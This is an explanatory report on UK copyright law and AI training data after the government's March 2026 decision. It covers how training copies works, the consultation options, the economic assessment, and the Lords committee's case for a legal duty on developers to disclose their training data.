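# UK reliance on industry-led licensing for AI training data after March 2026

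## Copyright law, AI training and the choice made in March 2026

Generative AI models, which produce text, images and music on request, learn from very large collections of existing works, many of them protected by copyright. In the United Kingdom, anyone who copies a protected work normally needs permission from its right holder, the person or company that owns the copyright, who may not be the creator. Since late 2024 the government has been considering whether to change that rule for AI developers. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March 2026, the government dropped the change it had first favoured, which would have let developers copy any work they could lawfully access unless its right holder had opted out, and did not choose a replacement. Developers and right holders continue to negotiate licences among themselves under the existing law,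 and the government has said it will keep that position under review.

### Where copying happens

A developer first needs a dataset. Some developers license one. Google and OpenAI, for example, have agreements with Reddit that let them train on its users' posts. Many rely on material gathered from the open internet by web crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and download web pages. Common Crawl, a widely used collection, hosts the pages themselves. The LAION datasets pair descriptions with links to images, so each user has to download the images. Another collection, the Pile, once included Books3, a set of pirated books. Anyone who downloads these works copies each one, and this is the clearest act of copying in the process.

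Developers make more copies as they prepare the data. They remove duplicates, filter out poor or harmful material and turn text into tokens, short units that the model processes as numbers. Developers of image models often compress pictures into a compact numerical form as well. The law covers copies in any medium, so a compressed version is a copy if it keeps the author's creative expression. The UK government used a drawing of a cartoon mouse as its example. Every mouse has ears and whiskers, but the artist chose their shape in the drawing, so a compressed file that preserves that shape is still a copy. Lawyers and developers disagree about whether the most abstract representations preserve any creative expression.

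Pre-training is the long first stage of learning. A language model receives part of a sentence and predicts the missing word. An image model of the common "diffusion" type receives a picture with noise added to it and predicts the noise. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Google told the government that the result is a network of "learned relationships", not a database, but many right holders contest this description. Models sometimes memorise a work, especially one that appears many times in the data. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. The dispute matters more for the legal status of the finished model than for training, because the developer has already copied the works to train it.

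Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually specialised, set of data. A firm that wants a legal research tool might fine-tune a general model on legislation and case law. It downloads and prepares the new material much as the original developer did, which raises the same copyright questions. The main difference is who does the work, and where. The Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, told the government that many UK startups operate at the "application layer", adapting models that others have built. These firms are less able to move the work abroad, so UK law is more likely to apply to them. Specialist data is also harder to find on the open web, so its owner can charge for access.

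In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches outside documents when a user asks a question, and the model bases its answer on them. AI search summaries work this way. RAG involves no training, but if the system downloads protected pages to a computer in the UK, that is still copying. Sometimes permission is implied. For example, someone who emails a company can expect it to store and search the message. Most news publishers would argue that putting an article online gives no such permission. Up-to-date reporting is among the most valuable material for RAG.

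### What UK law permits

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives right holders control over "restricted acts", which include copying a work, distributing copies and making the work available online. Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a journalist may report the facts in another journalist's article but may not reproduce the article. Developers draw on this distinction when they say that models learn patterns, although software has to copy the expression before it can extract the patterns. The composer, the lyricist, the performers and the record producer may also each hold rights in a single pop song, and a developer may need permission from all of them.

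Two of the Act's exceptions come up in arguments about AI. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 28A* (1988), which dates in its present form from 2003, allows temporary copies, with browser caches the standard example. The copy must be transient or incidental, and it must be a built-in and necessary step in a technical process. Its sole purpose must be to enable either transmission in a network by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work, and it must have no independent economic significance. Some developers argue that the exception extends to training. The Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, opened the government's consultation with *Copyright and AI* (2024), which says that "it is not clear if this would be the case".

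All the conditions must be met, and several are hard for commercial training to meet. A developer who stores a dataset for repeated training runs would struggle to show that the copies are transient, and a cleaned and sorted dataset can be worth a lot of money in its own right. The section also excludes computer programs and databases, which is a problem for anyone training a model on code.

The other exception covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of content to find patterns. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A* (1988), added in 2014, allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where possible. Contract terms that forbid such copying have no force. Researchers still have to buy subscriptions to the material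 they want to read, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains.

A company training a model for sale does not meet the non-commercial condition. The harder case is a model that a university trains for research and a company later sells. Section 29A makes it an infringement to pass the copied works to someone else, or use them for another purpose, without the owner's authority, but it has no express rule about a model derived from those copies. RELX, a publisher and data analytics company, asked the government for guidance that developers must obtain licences before commercialising such a model. The Centre for Regulation of the Creative Economy (CREATe) at the University of Glasgow argued that the exception can cover some training but not the whole life of an AI system.

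Both exceptions, like the right to stop copying, apply only within the UK. Copyright is territorial, so each copy is subject to the law of the country where it is made. Large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, outside the UK and usually in the United States. There they rely on "fair use", a defence that American courts assess case by case. A British novelist whose book a company copies in California therefore has to seek a remedy under American law. Getty Images' High Court case against Stability AI raised the separate question of whether UK law applies to the finished model when a company brings it into the country.

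### Kinds of licence

Where the law requires permission, a developer can get it through a direct licence or a collective licence. A direct licence is negotiated between one right holder and one developer, typically for a large catalogue such as a newspaper archive or an image library. A collective licence is a single licence from a collective management organisation (CMO), which licenses works for many right holders and shares out the fees. Right holders join a CMO by choice, so a collective licence covers only the works that the CMO's members have put forward.

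Extended collective licensing (ECL) fills that gap. The government authorises a CMO to license the works of non-members too, unless they opt out. The CMO must first show that it is significantly representative of the right holders affected. The UK had no authorised ECL scheme in operation in March 2026. Statutory licensing goes further because owners cannot refuse. The law itself gives users the right to use works in return for a payment set by law or by a public body. India's government proposed a scheme of this type for AI training in December 2025. The UK has no statutory licence for training, but its law includes a narrower right called equitable remuneration, which entitles creators to payment for a use they cannot forbid. Performers have that right when a broadcaster plays their recordings.

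### The consultation and the 2025 Act

The government ran its consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. "This status quo cannot continue," ministers wrote in the foreword. The Intellectual Property Office set out four options:

- Option 0 would leave the law as it is.
- Option 1 would require a licence for AI training in all cases. Firms offering services in the UK could not escape the requirement by training abroad.
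- Option 2 would create a broad exception, allowing data mining for any purpose with few or no restrictions and no way for right holders to opt out. Singapore has a law of this type.
- Option 3 was the opt-out exception. Developers could mine works they had lawful access to, for commercial purposes as well, unless the right holder had reserved the rights, for online works in a machine-readable form. Developers would also have to be more open about their training material.

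Ministers preferred option 3, an exception similar to one already in EU law. They promised not to introduce it without transparency measures.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill, already before Parliament, dealt mainly with data protection, data sharing and digital identity. The government had put no change to copyright law in it, but members of the House of Lords used it to press for one. They added clauses on compliance with UK copyright law and on transparency about web crawlers and training data, and the House of Commons took them out, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025). Baroness Kidron, who had first put forward the transparency amendments, and her supporters then tried again with revised versions. The central demand, according to the law firm BCLP's *Getting the balance right* (2025), would have required AI companies to disclose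 which copyright works they had used and given enforcement powers to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

The Lords asked for less over several rounds. One proposal, in the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be moved on consideration of Commons Amendments*, would have required ministers to make regulations on transparency. In a later one, in the UK Parliament's *Motion to be moved on consideration of Commons Reason*, the Lords asked for a ministerial statement within three months of the government's promised report, and a draft Bill. The Commons refused that too. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection, told MPs on 3 June that if the Bill passed as the government wanted, "not a single word of copyright law will have changed", according to Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025).

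In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a minister told the Lords that the Secretary of State regretted appearing to take a side by naming a preferred option. The government's chief whip complained in Hansard's *Commons Amendments* (2025) that the Lords had spent nearly 44 hours on the Bill by the last round, on 11 June. The two Houses agreed a text that day, and the Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June, as Taylor Wessing's *Game set and match* (2025) notes.

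The critics secured reporting duties. Section 135 of the Act required an economic impact assessment of the four options, and section 137 required an interim progress statement. Section 136, the *Report on the use of copyright works*, gave the government nine months to report on technical standards, access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing and enforcement. The government had to make proposals on each of these, covering AI systems developed in the UK and abroad, and consider the effect on individuals and small firms. The section did not oblige ministers to legislate.

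### What respondents wanted

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the government's online survey and 1,410 by email. About eighty officials read them without AI tools, according to the UK government's progress statement of December 2025, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. That statement and the March 2026 report give different figures for the same question.

| Preferred option | Online responses only (December 2025) | Online and email responses (March 2026) |
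|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 1: licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: broad exception | 0.5% | "very low" |
| 3: opt-out exception | 3% | 3% |

The 88% and 81% figures cover different groups of respondents, so the fall does not show that anyone changed their mind. In December officials counted only people who had answered the online survey. For the March figure they also tried to record the preferences of people who had emailed, but not every email named an option. If both percentages are shares of all the responses in their group, the arithmetic suggests that roughly 400 of the 1,410 emails favoured option 1 and a similar number option 0, with most of the rest naming none. The law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal* (2026) still gave 88% when it summarised the March outcome.

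Neither number measures public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and most who did were creators or others with a stake in the creative industries. More than 3,000 responses used letter or survey templates circulated by campaigning organisations and individuals, and officials counted each one separately. The figures still show how little support the government's preferred option attracted. Many technology firms that wanted an exception also disliked this one, because they expected many right holders to opt out.

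Options 0 and 1 were also closer than the table suggests. Many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, especially through disclosure of training data.

### The outcome of 18 March 2026

The government published its report and economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the last day the Act allowed. The opt-out exception was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Slaughter and May point out that a House of Lords committee had urged ministers to rule it out for good, but ministers said only that they would not pursue the broad exception "at this time". They also left copyright law unchanged for models trained abroad, and proposed to develop best practice on transparency with industry before deciding whether to legislate.

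The UK government proposed not to intervene in licensing "at this stage", saying it lacked enough evidence to justify doing so. It will gather more evidence on alternatives, including a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research. It also described other ideas, including a broad exception with compulsory payment to right holders.

The 1988 Act therefore applies as before. A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, while one that does so abroad is subject to the law there. Neither has a general duty under UK law to disclose which works it used. In December 2024 the government wrote that waiting for the courts might never give the two industries the certainty they needed. By March 2026 it was waiting for court rulings in the UK, the United States and the EU, and for the licensing market to develop.

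## The government's case for waiting

Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the March 2026 report with a written statement to MPs. In the statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she wrote that the government "no longer has a preferred option" and that it would take time to get the policy right. According to the report, ministers would have to be confident that any reform would reward right holders fairly, protect them against unlawful use of their work and give AI developers access to high-quality content. They were not confident that any of the options they had consulted on would do this, and the creative and technology industries had not agreed on an alternative.

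### Decisions and open questions

The UK government left licensing and the law on models trained abroad as they were. It also declined to pursue a broad copyright exception without an opt-out, create a regulator for AI and copyright, or give that job to an existing regulator. It qualified each of these decisions with "at this stage" or "at this time".

Ministers did not appear to have clearly ruled out the opt-out exception, as a post on LexBlog noted. Some lawyers read the report as more final than it was. The law firm Simmons & Simmons described the government as ruling out the broad exception in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), but ministers had only declined to take it forward for now.

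The government left several other questions open. The narrower exception on which it wanted more evidence might cover scientific research and public-interest uses such as detecting harmful content online. The government also kept the option of legislating on input transparency, meaning disclosure of the content that developers use to build their models. It promised to keep reviewing its position on models trained abroad. The only firm change it proposed to copyright law, which had little to do with training, was to end the UK's special protection for works that a computer generates without a human author.

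### The reasons for waiting

Ministers wanted to know how far copyright law holds back AI investment in the UK, but the evidence was mixed. The government's economic impact assessment cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that UK-based companies developed about 11% of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably one barrier to training advanced models in Britain, but they also pointed to energy costs and the supply of computing power. In a survey of UK AI startups, around a third were considering moving abroad. Over a quarter cited better funding or a larger market, and just over a tenth cited regulation of any kind.

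Copyright seemed to matter even less to businesses that only use AI, about 1% of which told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their adoption of it. The UK's AI sector had more than doubled its output in a year under the existing law, to £12 billion in 2024. That growth weakens the claim that the sector urgently needs an exception, although the same officials accepted that the law effectively prevents companies from training foundation models in the UK. If the main obstacles are money and computing power, an exception could deprive right holders of licensing income and bring little investment in return. Kendall's statement included measures aimed at those obstacles, among them £500 million for a unit to build British AI businesses and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers.

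Another reason to wait was that the licensing market was still new. Companies were trying out direct licences, collective licences and systems that charge web crawlers for access, and a law written in 2026 might favour an arrangement that later proves unsuitable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned policymakers in its consultation response not to "pre-judge the end state" of a fast-moving technology. The Society of Authors, by contrast, complained that the government's proposals were already creating uncertainty and damaging the market for its members' work. The government may have eased these problems by dropping its preferred option, but it is prolonging them by keeping other exceptions under consideration.

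The government's general rule is to leave licensing to the market unless market failures require it to step in. Yet its own economists listed four such failures. Anyone can copy works that are openly available online, so their owners struggle to charge for them. Developers know what they trained on, but right holders usually do not. Companies hesitate to invest in shared standards while others hold back and lawsuits continue. A small number of large developers can weaken right holders' bargaining position. Officials did not argue that the market was free of these failures, so the case for waiting depends on the lack of evidence that a particular intervention would correct them.

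The market was harder to judge because licensing contracts are confidential and the parties seldom publish the price, the permitted uses or the share that reaches individual creators. Officials relied largely on press reports and on a count of announced deals compiled by CREATe, the Glasgow research centre. Most of those deals involved large right holders, and many covered archives or other material that a crawler could not freely reach. The deals are therefore weak evidence that developers will pay for works they can already download. The government said it would learn what it could from past deals while respecting their confidentiality. This is a better argument for research than for delay, because waiting alone will not make the contracts public.

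Foreign law was also unsettled. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in American courts, mostly about fair use. In the EU, courts were still interpreting the opt-out exception, and one national court had referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish summaries of their training material had applied only since August 2025. The government expected the law in both places to become clearer within about a year. If American judges decide that training requires a licence, developers may have to pay for British works without any new British law. If they decide it does not, a UK exception would offer those developers little they cannot already get at home.

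Most foundation models are trained abroad, and officials knew of no company training a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its day, in a UK data centre. Stricter UK rules on copying would not apply to training abroad. Parliament could instead set conditions on which models companies may offer in the UK, but developers might then withdraw their models, delay them or remove features, which would also hurt British startups that build on them. A copyright exception would make training in the UK lawful but might not attract developers, who also compare energy prices, computing facilities and other countries' copyright law when choosing a location.

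### The economic impact assessment

In a mostly qualitative assessment, officials considered how the four consultation options would affect copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small firms. They put no monetary value on any option's costs and benefits and did not recommend an option, because the evidence was changing too quickly. Any future legislation would need its own full assessment.

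The officials compared each option with two possible futures under the existing law. In the first, developers go on training in permissive countries and pay for few of the works that are openly available online. In the second, court rulings, foreign legislation or better tools for blocking crawlers lead to much more licensing. A broad UK exception would cost right holders relatively little in the first future, because developers would be using their online works abroad without payment anyway. It would cost them more in the second, because developers could use works for free in Britain that they would otherwise have to license. A requirement to license in all cases would add less in the second future, because developers would already be paying for more of what they use.

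This comparison is the strongest part of the government's argument about foreign courts. The value of a British reform depended on rulings those courts had not yet issued.

| Option | Right holders | AI developers and users | Figures that officials cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Licensing grows, though the most valuable deals may go to large right holders | Training general-purpose models in the UK remains difficult | AI sector worth £12 billion in 2024 and perhaps £20–90 billion in 2030 |
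| 1: licence in all cases | Licensing income may rise | Higher costs, and some models may arrive late or leave the UK | £2 billion of frontier development at risk, and part of a £55–140 billion gain from AI use in 2030 |
| 2: broad exception | Licensing income probably falls | The most helpful option for developers | Possible growth in frontier development (£2 billion) and the wider AI sector (£8 billion) |
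| 3: opt-out exception | Income could rise or fall with the number of opt-outs | Some benefit, which shrinks as more owners opt out | No separate estimate |

The amounts in the table are gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. They show the size of the activities that a reform might affect, not what any option would gain or lose. The £20–90 billion range is based on the AI sector's output growing by 10% to 40% a year from its 2024 level, rates taken from earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. The £55–140 billion range is based on estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of how much AI could raise productivity across the whole British economy, and only a fraction of that amount could depend on copyright.

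Officials linked that largest figure to option 1 because developers might withdraw leading models from the UK altogether. Their one example of a company holding back was Meta, which cancelled the European release of a Llama model in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. They also acknowledged that developers had not withdrawn models in response to the EU's transparency requirements. The likelihood of withdrawal from the UK depends on how licensing costs compare with British revenues, and officials had little evidence on either.

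The best-known figure for the creative industries' contribution, £146 billion in Kendall's statement, includes about £62 billion from IT, software and computer services, a category that contains much of the AI sector. Comparing that total with the £12 billion for AI therefore counts some companies twice.

Officials could not estimate how much licensing income each option would add or remove, or how many copyright owners would use an opt-out. They also lacked good evidence on fine-tuning, which British firms are more likely to carry out in the UK. Much of the survey evidence came from organisations with an interest in the result. Microsoft commissioned one study on data mining, and a trade association whose members largely support an exception commissioned another on how developers would respond to reform. The assessment is useful for identifying what the economic effects depend on, but it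 does not support the claim that any option, including no change, would be best for the economy.

### Opposition to legislating on licensing

The government had unusually broad support for not changing the law on licensing. The creative industries and the AI companies both told it to let the parties negotiate, as did members of its technical working group on licensing, though they had different reasons and wanted different things instead.

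UK Music, which represents organisations across the British music industry, called voluntary licensing "a proven model" that lets right holders set their own terms and keep control of their works. It opposed the opt-out exception because consent "must be obtained, never assumed". It wanted existing law to be applied more strongly and developers to be required to be open about their training material. A government-imposed licensing scheme could take away its members' power to refuse a licence or hold out for a better price.

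The British Copyright Council, an umbrella body for right holders, saw no direct role for government in licensing beyond encouraging developers to take licences, individually or collectively. It argued that a broad exception, with or without an opt-out, would breach the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty. It also asked for penalties high enough to deter infringement.

The technology trade body techUK also wanted an "industry-led approach", so that agreements could reflect the different needs of right holders and developers. Its smaller members struggled to obtain data at scale, and some members saw the opt-out exception as the minimum the UK needed to remain competitive. techUK asked for transparency requirements that varied with the type of model and did not compromise security. Many other technology companies opposed making licensing a general condition of training, so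 they ideally wanted a copyright exception alongside a market without government intervention.

The two industries therefore agreed only that ministers should not set prices or force companies into collective licences. Hardly anyone in the creative industries asked the government to do nothing, and creative respondents expected licensing to grow once developers had to disclose their sources. The government could fairly cite their responses as a reason not to regulate licensing terms, but not as a reason to delay a disclosure law.

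Licensing also had dissenters. The Musicians' Union and the British Equity Collecting Society, which collects payments for performers, suggested a right to equitable remuneration. A research centre at Bournemouth University suggested a levy on AI systems. Other creative bodies proposed tax credits for developers that complied with copyright law or took licences. Several of these proposals came from people who doubted that a deal between a developer and a large right holder would bring much money to the work's creator.

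### The work promised in March

Kendall's statement named four areas of work and repeated an existing commitment to a licensing marketplace:

- **Digital replicas.** The government would consult in the summer of 2026 on harm from AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.
- **Labelling.** A taskforce would propose best practice for labelling AI-generated content and publish an interim report in the autumn.
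- **Creator control and transparency.** The government would publish a review of the ways creators can control their works online, covering technical standards and best practice on input transparency. It would use the review to decide whether there were gaps for it to fill.
- **Independent creatives.** A working group would consider whether the government should help individuals and smaller creative organisations to license their work.
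- **Creative Content Exchange (CCE).** This government-backed marketplace for digitised cultural and creative material was to have a working pilot platform by summer 2026.

The first two items had dates, but they concern what AI systems produce. The review of creator control and the working group are more relevant to the dispute over training data, but Kendall's statement gave no date for either.

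The government also promised to fill the gaps in its evidence. It had commissioned research on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing, which it hoped would help quantify the effects of reform. In its study of the AI sector, it would ask developers how copyright affects them, especially when they fine-tune models or build products on existing ones. It would separately survey other businesses on whether copyright discourages them from adopting AI. The March 2026 report added talks with other countries, including at the World Intellectual Property Organization, and work on the obstacles to enforcing copyright, especially for people and firms with few resources.

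### The charge of delay

Ministers had some reason for their caution. Kendall and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had already admitted to a House of Lords committee that nobody had found workable systems for transparency or for opting out, as Pinsent Masons reported in *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’*. Both were essential parts of the option ministers had abandoned. Two law firms, Simmons & Simmons and Squire Patton Boggs, nevertheless described the outcome as kicking the can down the road, the latter in *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Simmons & Simmons counted five years of consultation that had left the law essentially unchanged.

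A more serious objection is that waiting favours developers. While officials gather evidence, companies can continue to train abroad on British works without paying, and a company that can do so has little reason to buy a licence for them. Officials describe this result in their own scenario of a limited licensing market. Right holders who need income now may also accept poor terms, which could then become the benchmark for later deals.

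The lack of disclosure also makes the missing evidence hard to collect. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, points out that creators cannot act on an infringement they do not know about. In one survey that officials cited, 99% of creators said that developers had scraped their work without consent. In another survey, 22% of artists had identified that developers used their work for training, while 63% were unsure. The surveys asked different people and probably different questions, but the gap suggests how much respondents have to guess. Research on creative businesses can measure what they earn from licences, but not what developers took without a licence unless the developers disclose it.

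The Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a similar case for action in a report published twelve days before the government's. It warned that inaction could leave Britain's creative economy dependent on opaque AI systems from overseas, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). In her statement, Kendall cited the committee's view that getting the policy right would take time. But the committee also asked for a mandatory transparency framework, as Wiggin notes in *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, and ministers did not propose one.

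The government argues that a British law could do little about training abroad without risking the supply of AI models, and that conditions are improving without one. The licensing market is growing, and right holders in Britain can use the information that companies publish under EU and Californian transparency rules. American court rulings may push developers further towards licensing. A new regulator would need funding and would add another set of rules for companies that already comply with the EU's.

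The government's case for waiting is stronger against new licensing rules than against a duty to disclose. Ministers were relying on foreign transparency laws to help British right holders, and their own officials said the EU's requirements had not driven models out of Europe. Ministers could reply that copying the EU rules would add little for large right holders who already operate there, though their officials thought smaller ones might gain more.

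Ministers held to their position when they replied to the committee on 15 May 2026. They had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, welcomed their retreat from the opt-out exception but said that best practice on transparency would not be enough. In WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she agreed that a licensing market was emerging but saw this as a reason for the government to act now and create the conditions for it to work. Ministers had promised to keep watching the market but had not said when or how they would judge its success.

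## The case for licensing backed by a legal duty to disclose

Most creative-industry bodies agree with the government that companies should negotiate their own licences. But they argue that right holders cannot negotiate properly while developers keep their training data secret, so they want Parliament to require disclosure. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the fullest case for this in *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), after hearing 21 witnesses and receiving 29 written submissions from both sides. The committee thought right holders already had strong rights but could not enforce them, and it saw no need for wider reform of copyright law.

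### How secrecy affects payment

To win a copyright case, a right holder must show that it owns a protected work and that the defendant copied all or a substantial part of it. The claimant can usually point to the copy, such as a photograph on somebody else's website. But a developer's training copies are on its own computers, and right holders told the committee that they had no practical way to check those copies for their works.

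A model's output sometimes reveals that its developer copied a work. The committee cited research in which specialist methods extracted near-verbatim copies of entire books from commercial models. But Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies for licensing their training data, said that probing a model takes time and does not always work. Google and Microsoft said that newer systems are designed to avoid reproducing their sources. A model may also never reproduce a novel it was trained on. Searching for infringing output is no easier, at least for photographers, whose trade association cited an estimate of 34 million new synthetic images a day.

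A right holder who has good reason to suspect copying still has to pay to bring a case. England's specialist intellectual property court has a small claims track for disputes worth up to £10,000, where people can manage without a lawyer but still have to prove the copying. British courts generally base damages on the owner's loss or the infringer's profit, while American law also offers fixed sums for each work without proof of loss. Since the loss from training on a single book may be small, a British author could win and still lose money. After the High Court ruled on its case against Stability AI, Getty Images said in a press release, which the UK government quoted, that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one company, and it called for stronger transparency rules.

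If developers face little risk of a claim, they have little reason to pay for works they can download. Paying can put them at a disadvantage. Newton-Rex told the committee that he knew of investors who had turned companies down because those companies licensed their data and their competitors did not. Disclosure would also help the parties agree a price. The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for visual artists, said that right holders need to know how their works are used to judge what a licence is worth.

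Some evidence links legal claims to licences. The UK government noted that Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group reached licensing agreements with Udio, an AI music service, after legal disputes with it. Both companies could afford a dispute without a disclosure law, but a small publisher or a photographer probably could not.

The argument is weaker on whether proof of copying gives rights holders a legal claim. Disclosure can show that a developer copied a work, but the copying may have been lawful where it took place. Google's Roxanne Carter told the committee that the company did not believe it should have to license content freely available on the open web. A developer with that view could train in the United States, publish a complete list of its sources and still refuse to pay, unless American courts rejected its fair use defence. A disclosure duty would therefore help most where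 a licence is already necessary, as it generally is for commercial training and fine-tuning in the UK.

### The committee's proposals and the government's reply

The committee wanted large AI developers to have a statutory duty to disclose, with lighter obligations for smaller British firms. A regulator would set the format of the reports, monitor compliance and take enforcement action, and the committee suggested that public procurement could also encourage compliance. In principle the duty would cover every model available in the UK, wherever the developer had trained it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) described the committee's proposal on foreign training as "relatively limited". The committee also asked ministers to avoid giving companies a reason to move training abroad or delay the release of models.

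The committee called for a legal duty to disclose and for protecting the incentive to license. It said ministers should immediately rule out an opt-out exception and publish a final policy within a year. It also rejected the comparison developers often make between AI training and human learning. According to Pinsent Masons, the committee wanted the courts to judge training under ordinary copyright principles and clearly defined exceptions.

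The committee doubted that voluntary codes would be enough, and recent British experience supports that doubt. The previous government set up a working group to write a voluntary code on AI training by summer 2023, but its members could not agree and the government dropped the plan. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers has fared better. Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, had been "very sceptical" of it but told the committee that companies appeared to be following it. But the EU code rests on a binding law, and companies that sign it are presumed to have met their legal obligations. A British code without such a law would not offer companies that benefit.

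Before the committee reported, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told it that transparency requirements were something "which industry cannot do itself" and that the government had committed to introducing them. But the government did not propose a statutory duty in its May reply. It accepted that developers need licences unless an exception applies, but on transparency it only repeated its March promises to watch foreign rules and publish a review, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. The Society for Computers and Law reported the government's concern that disclosure could be costly for smaller companies or push training overseas.

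Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, suggested in comments published by WiredGov that the government could require transparency from companies that its new Sovereign AI Fund supports. Ministers could presumably do that without legislation, but it would affect only companies that want its funding.

### What a duty could require

The EU and California already require some disclosure. Their rules apply to companies that offer AI there, even if they train it elsewhere. The UK government compared the two sets of rules in its March 2026 report.

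| | EU training-data summary | California's Training Data Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems and services |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Datasets | Types and amounts of data, and the main publicly available datasets | Sources and owners of the datasets |
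| Copyright | How the provider respects right holders' opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Web crawlers | Their names, their purpose and the type of content they collected | No specific requirement |
| Individual works | No list required | No list required |

A novelist might learn from an EU summary that a developer used Common Crawl and its own crawler, but not whether either had collected her book. The answer to California's question about copyright would be even less useful to her, because almost any large collection of web pages contains protected works. Both laws can help a large publisher identify a developer worth investigating, but neither provides the proof the publisher would need in court. The Lords committee therefore wanted British rules to go beyond the EU's summaries.

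Most creative bodies want information about individual works. The News Media Association asked for file names, document identifiers and the name of the publisher from which the developer took each item. The collecting societies DACS and PICSEL and the think tank Convocation Research and Design Labs drew up a ten-point model. Under it, developers would have to publish the web addresses of online sources, details of each work, where they trained the model and their legal basis for using each dataset. They would also have to publish the share that each source contributed to training, which could reveal much more about how a company builds its models than a list of sources would.

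Some respondents proposed that developers name their datasets publicly but give details of individual works only to right holders who asked. The UK government reported proposals to model these requests on the subject access request, which people use to find out what personal data an organisation holds about them. The developer would need a searchable record of its training data but would not have to publish it.

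The committee suggested that right holders could put such questions to a regulator, which would receive the information in confidence. It took the idea from the EU's voluntary code, which includes a form that developers complete for regulators and for companies that build on their models. As the committee describes it, though, the form covers the type and origin of the data and the number of items, but does not list individual works. A regulator with only that information could not tell a novelist whether a developer had used her book. The British version would have to require more detail or allow the regulator to order a search. Nandy and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the committee they were willing to consider the idea.

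The British Copyright Council proposes to address the problem of proof with a law requiring developers to publish a "transparency usage report". If a developer did not, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. This would give developers a reason to disclose even if no regulator was checking. The presumption would establish only use, so the court would still have to decide whether UK law applied and whether the use infringed copyright.

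The stronger proposals would all need an enforcer. Kendall doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had the resources, and the committee did not name an alternative. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, suggested duties that right holders could enforce themselves, because public regulation brings bureaucracy and cost. That would save public money, but creators who cannot afford to sue for infringement may not be able to afford a disclosure claim either.

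### Developers' objections

Developers say a full list would be impossibly long. Carter told the committee that asking Google for every web address would be "asking us to summarise the internet". Newton-Rex replied that AI companies already keep detailed records of their training data. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property academic at the University of Sussex, thought that listing every page would be technically demanding but that developers could feasibly keep records of their sources.

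Some developers have published far more than the law requires. The Swiss AI Initiative released details of the training datasets for its Apertus model, and the Allen Institute for AI published the data pipelines for its OLMo models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, told the UK government that, with the right tools, documentation is not an undue burden. These organisations promote open development and do not have the same secrets to protect as OpenAI or Google. Their work is good evidence that detailed disclosure is technically possible, but weaker evidence that a commercial developer could do it at little cost.

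Companies also say they cannot tell who owns what they collect. The UK has no register of copyright works, ownership information is often missing, and one news article may contain photographs that belong to several other people. This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to license everything it uses, but it matters less for disclosure, because a developer can list the files or web addresses it collected and leave right holders to identify their own works.

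The objection about trade secrets is stronger. OpenAI told the committee that companies invest heavily in refining their data, and that listing individual works or web addresses would reveal to competitors what they had learned. Guadamuz also thought publishing a full list would raise commercial concerns. Google added that detailed disclosure could help people attack a model. These are better arguments against publication than against disclosure to a regulator, although a regulator would have to keep very valuable records secure. OpenAI preferred "aggregate, non-specific disclosures", and Google said high-level summaries might be feasible. Such summaries would not solve the right holders' problem of proof.

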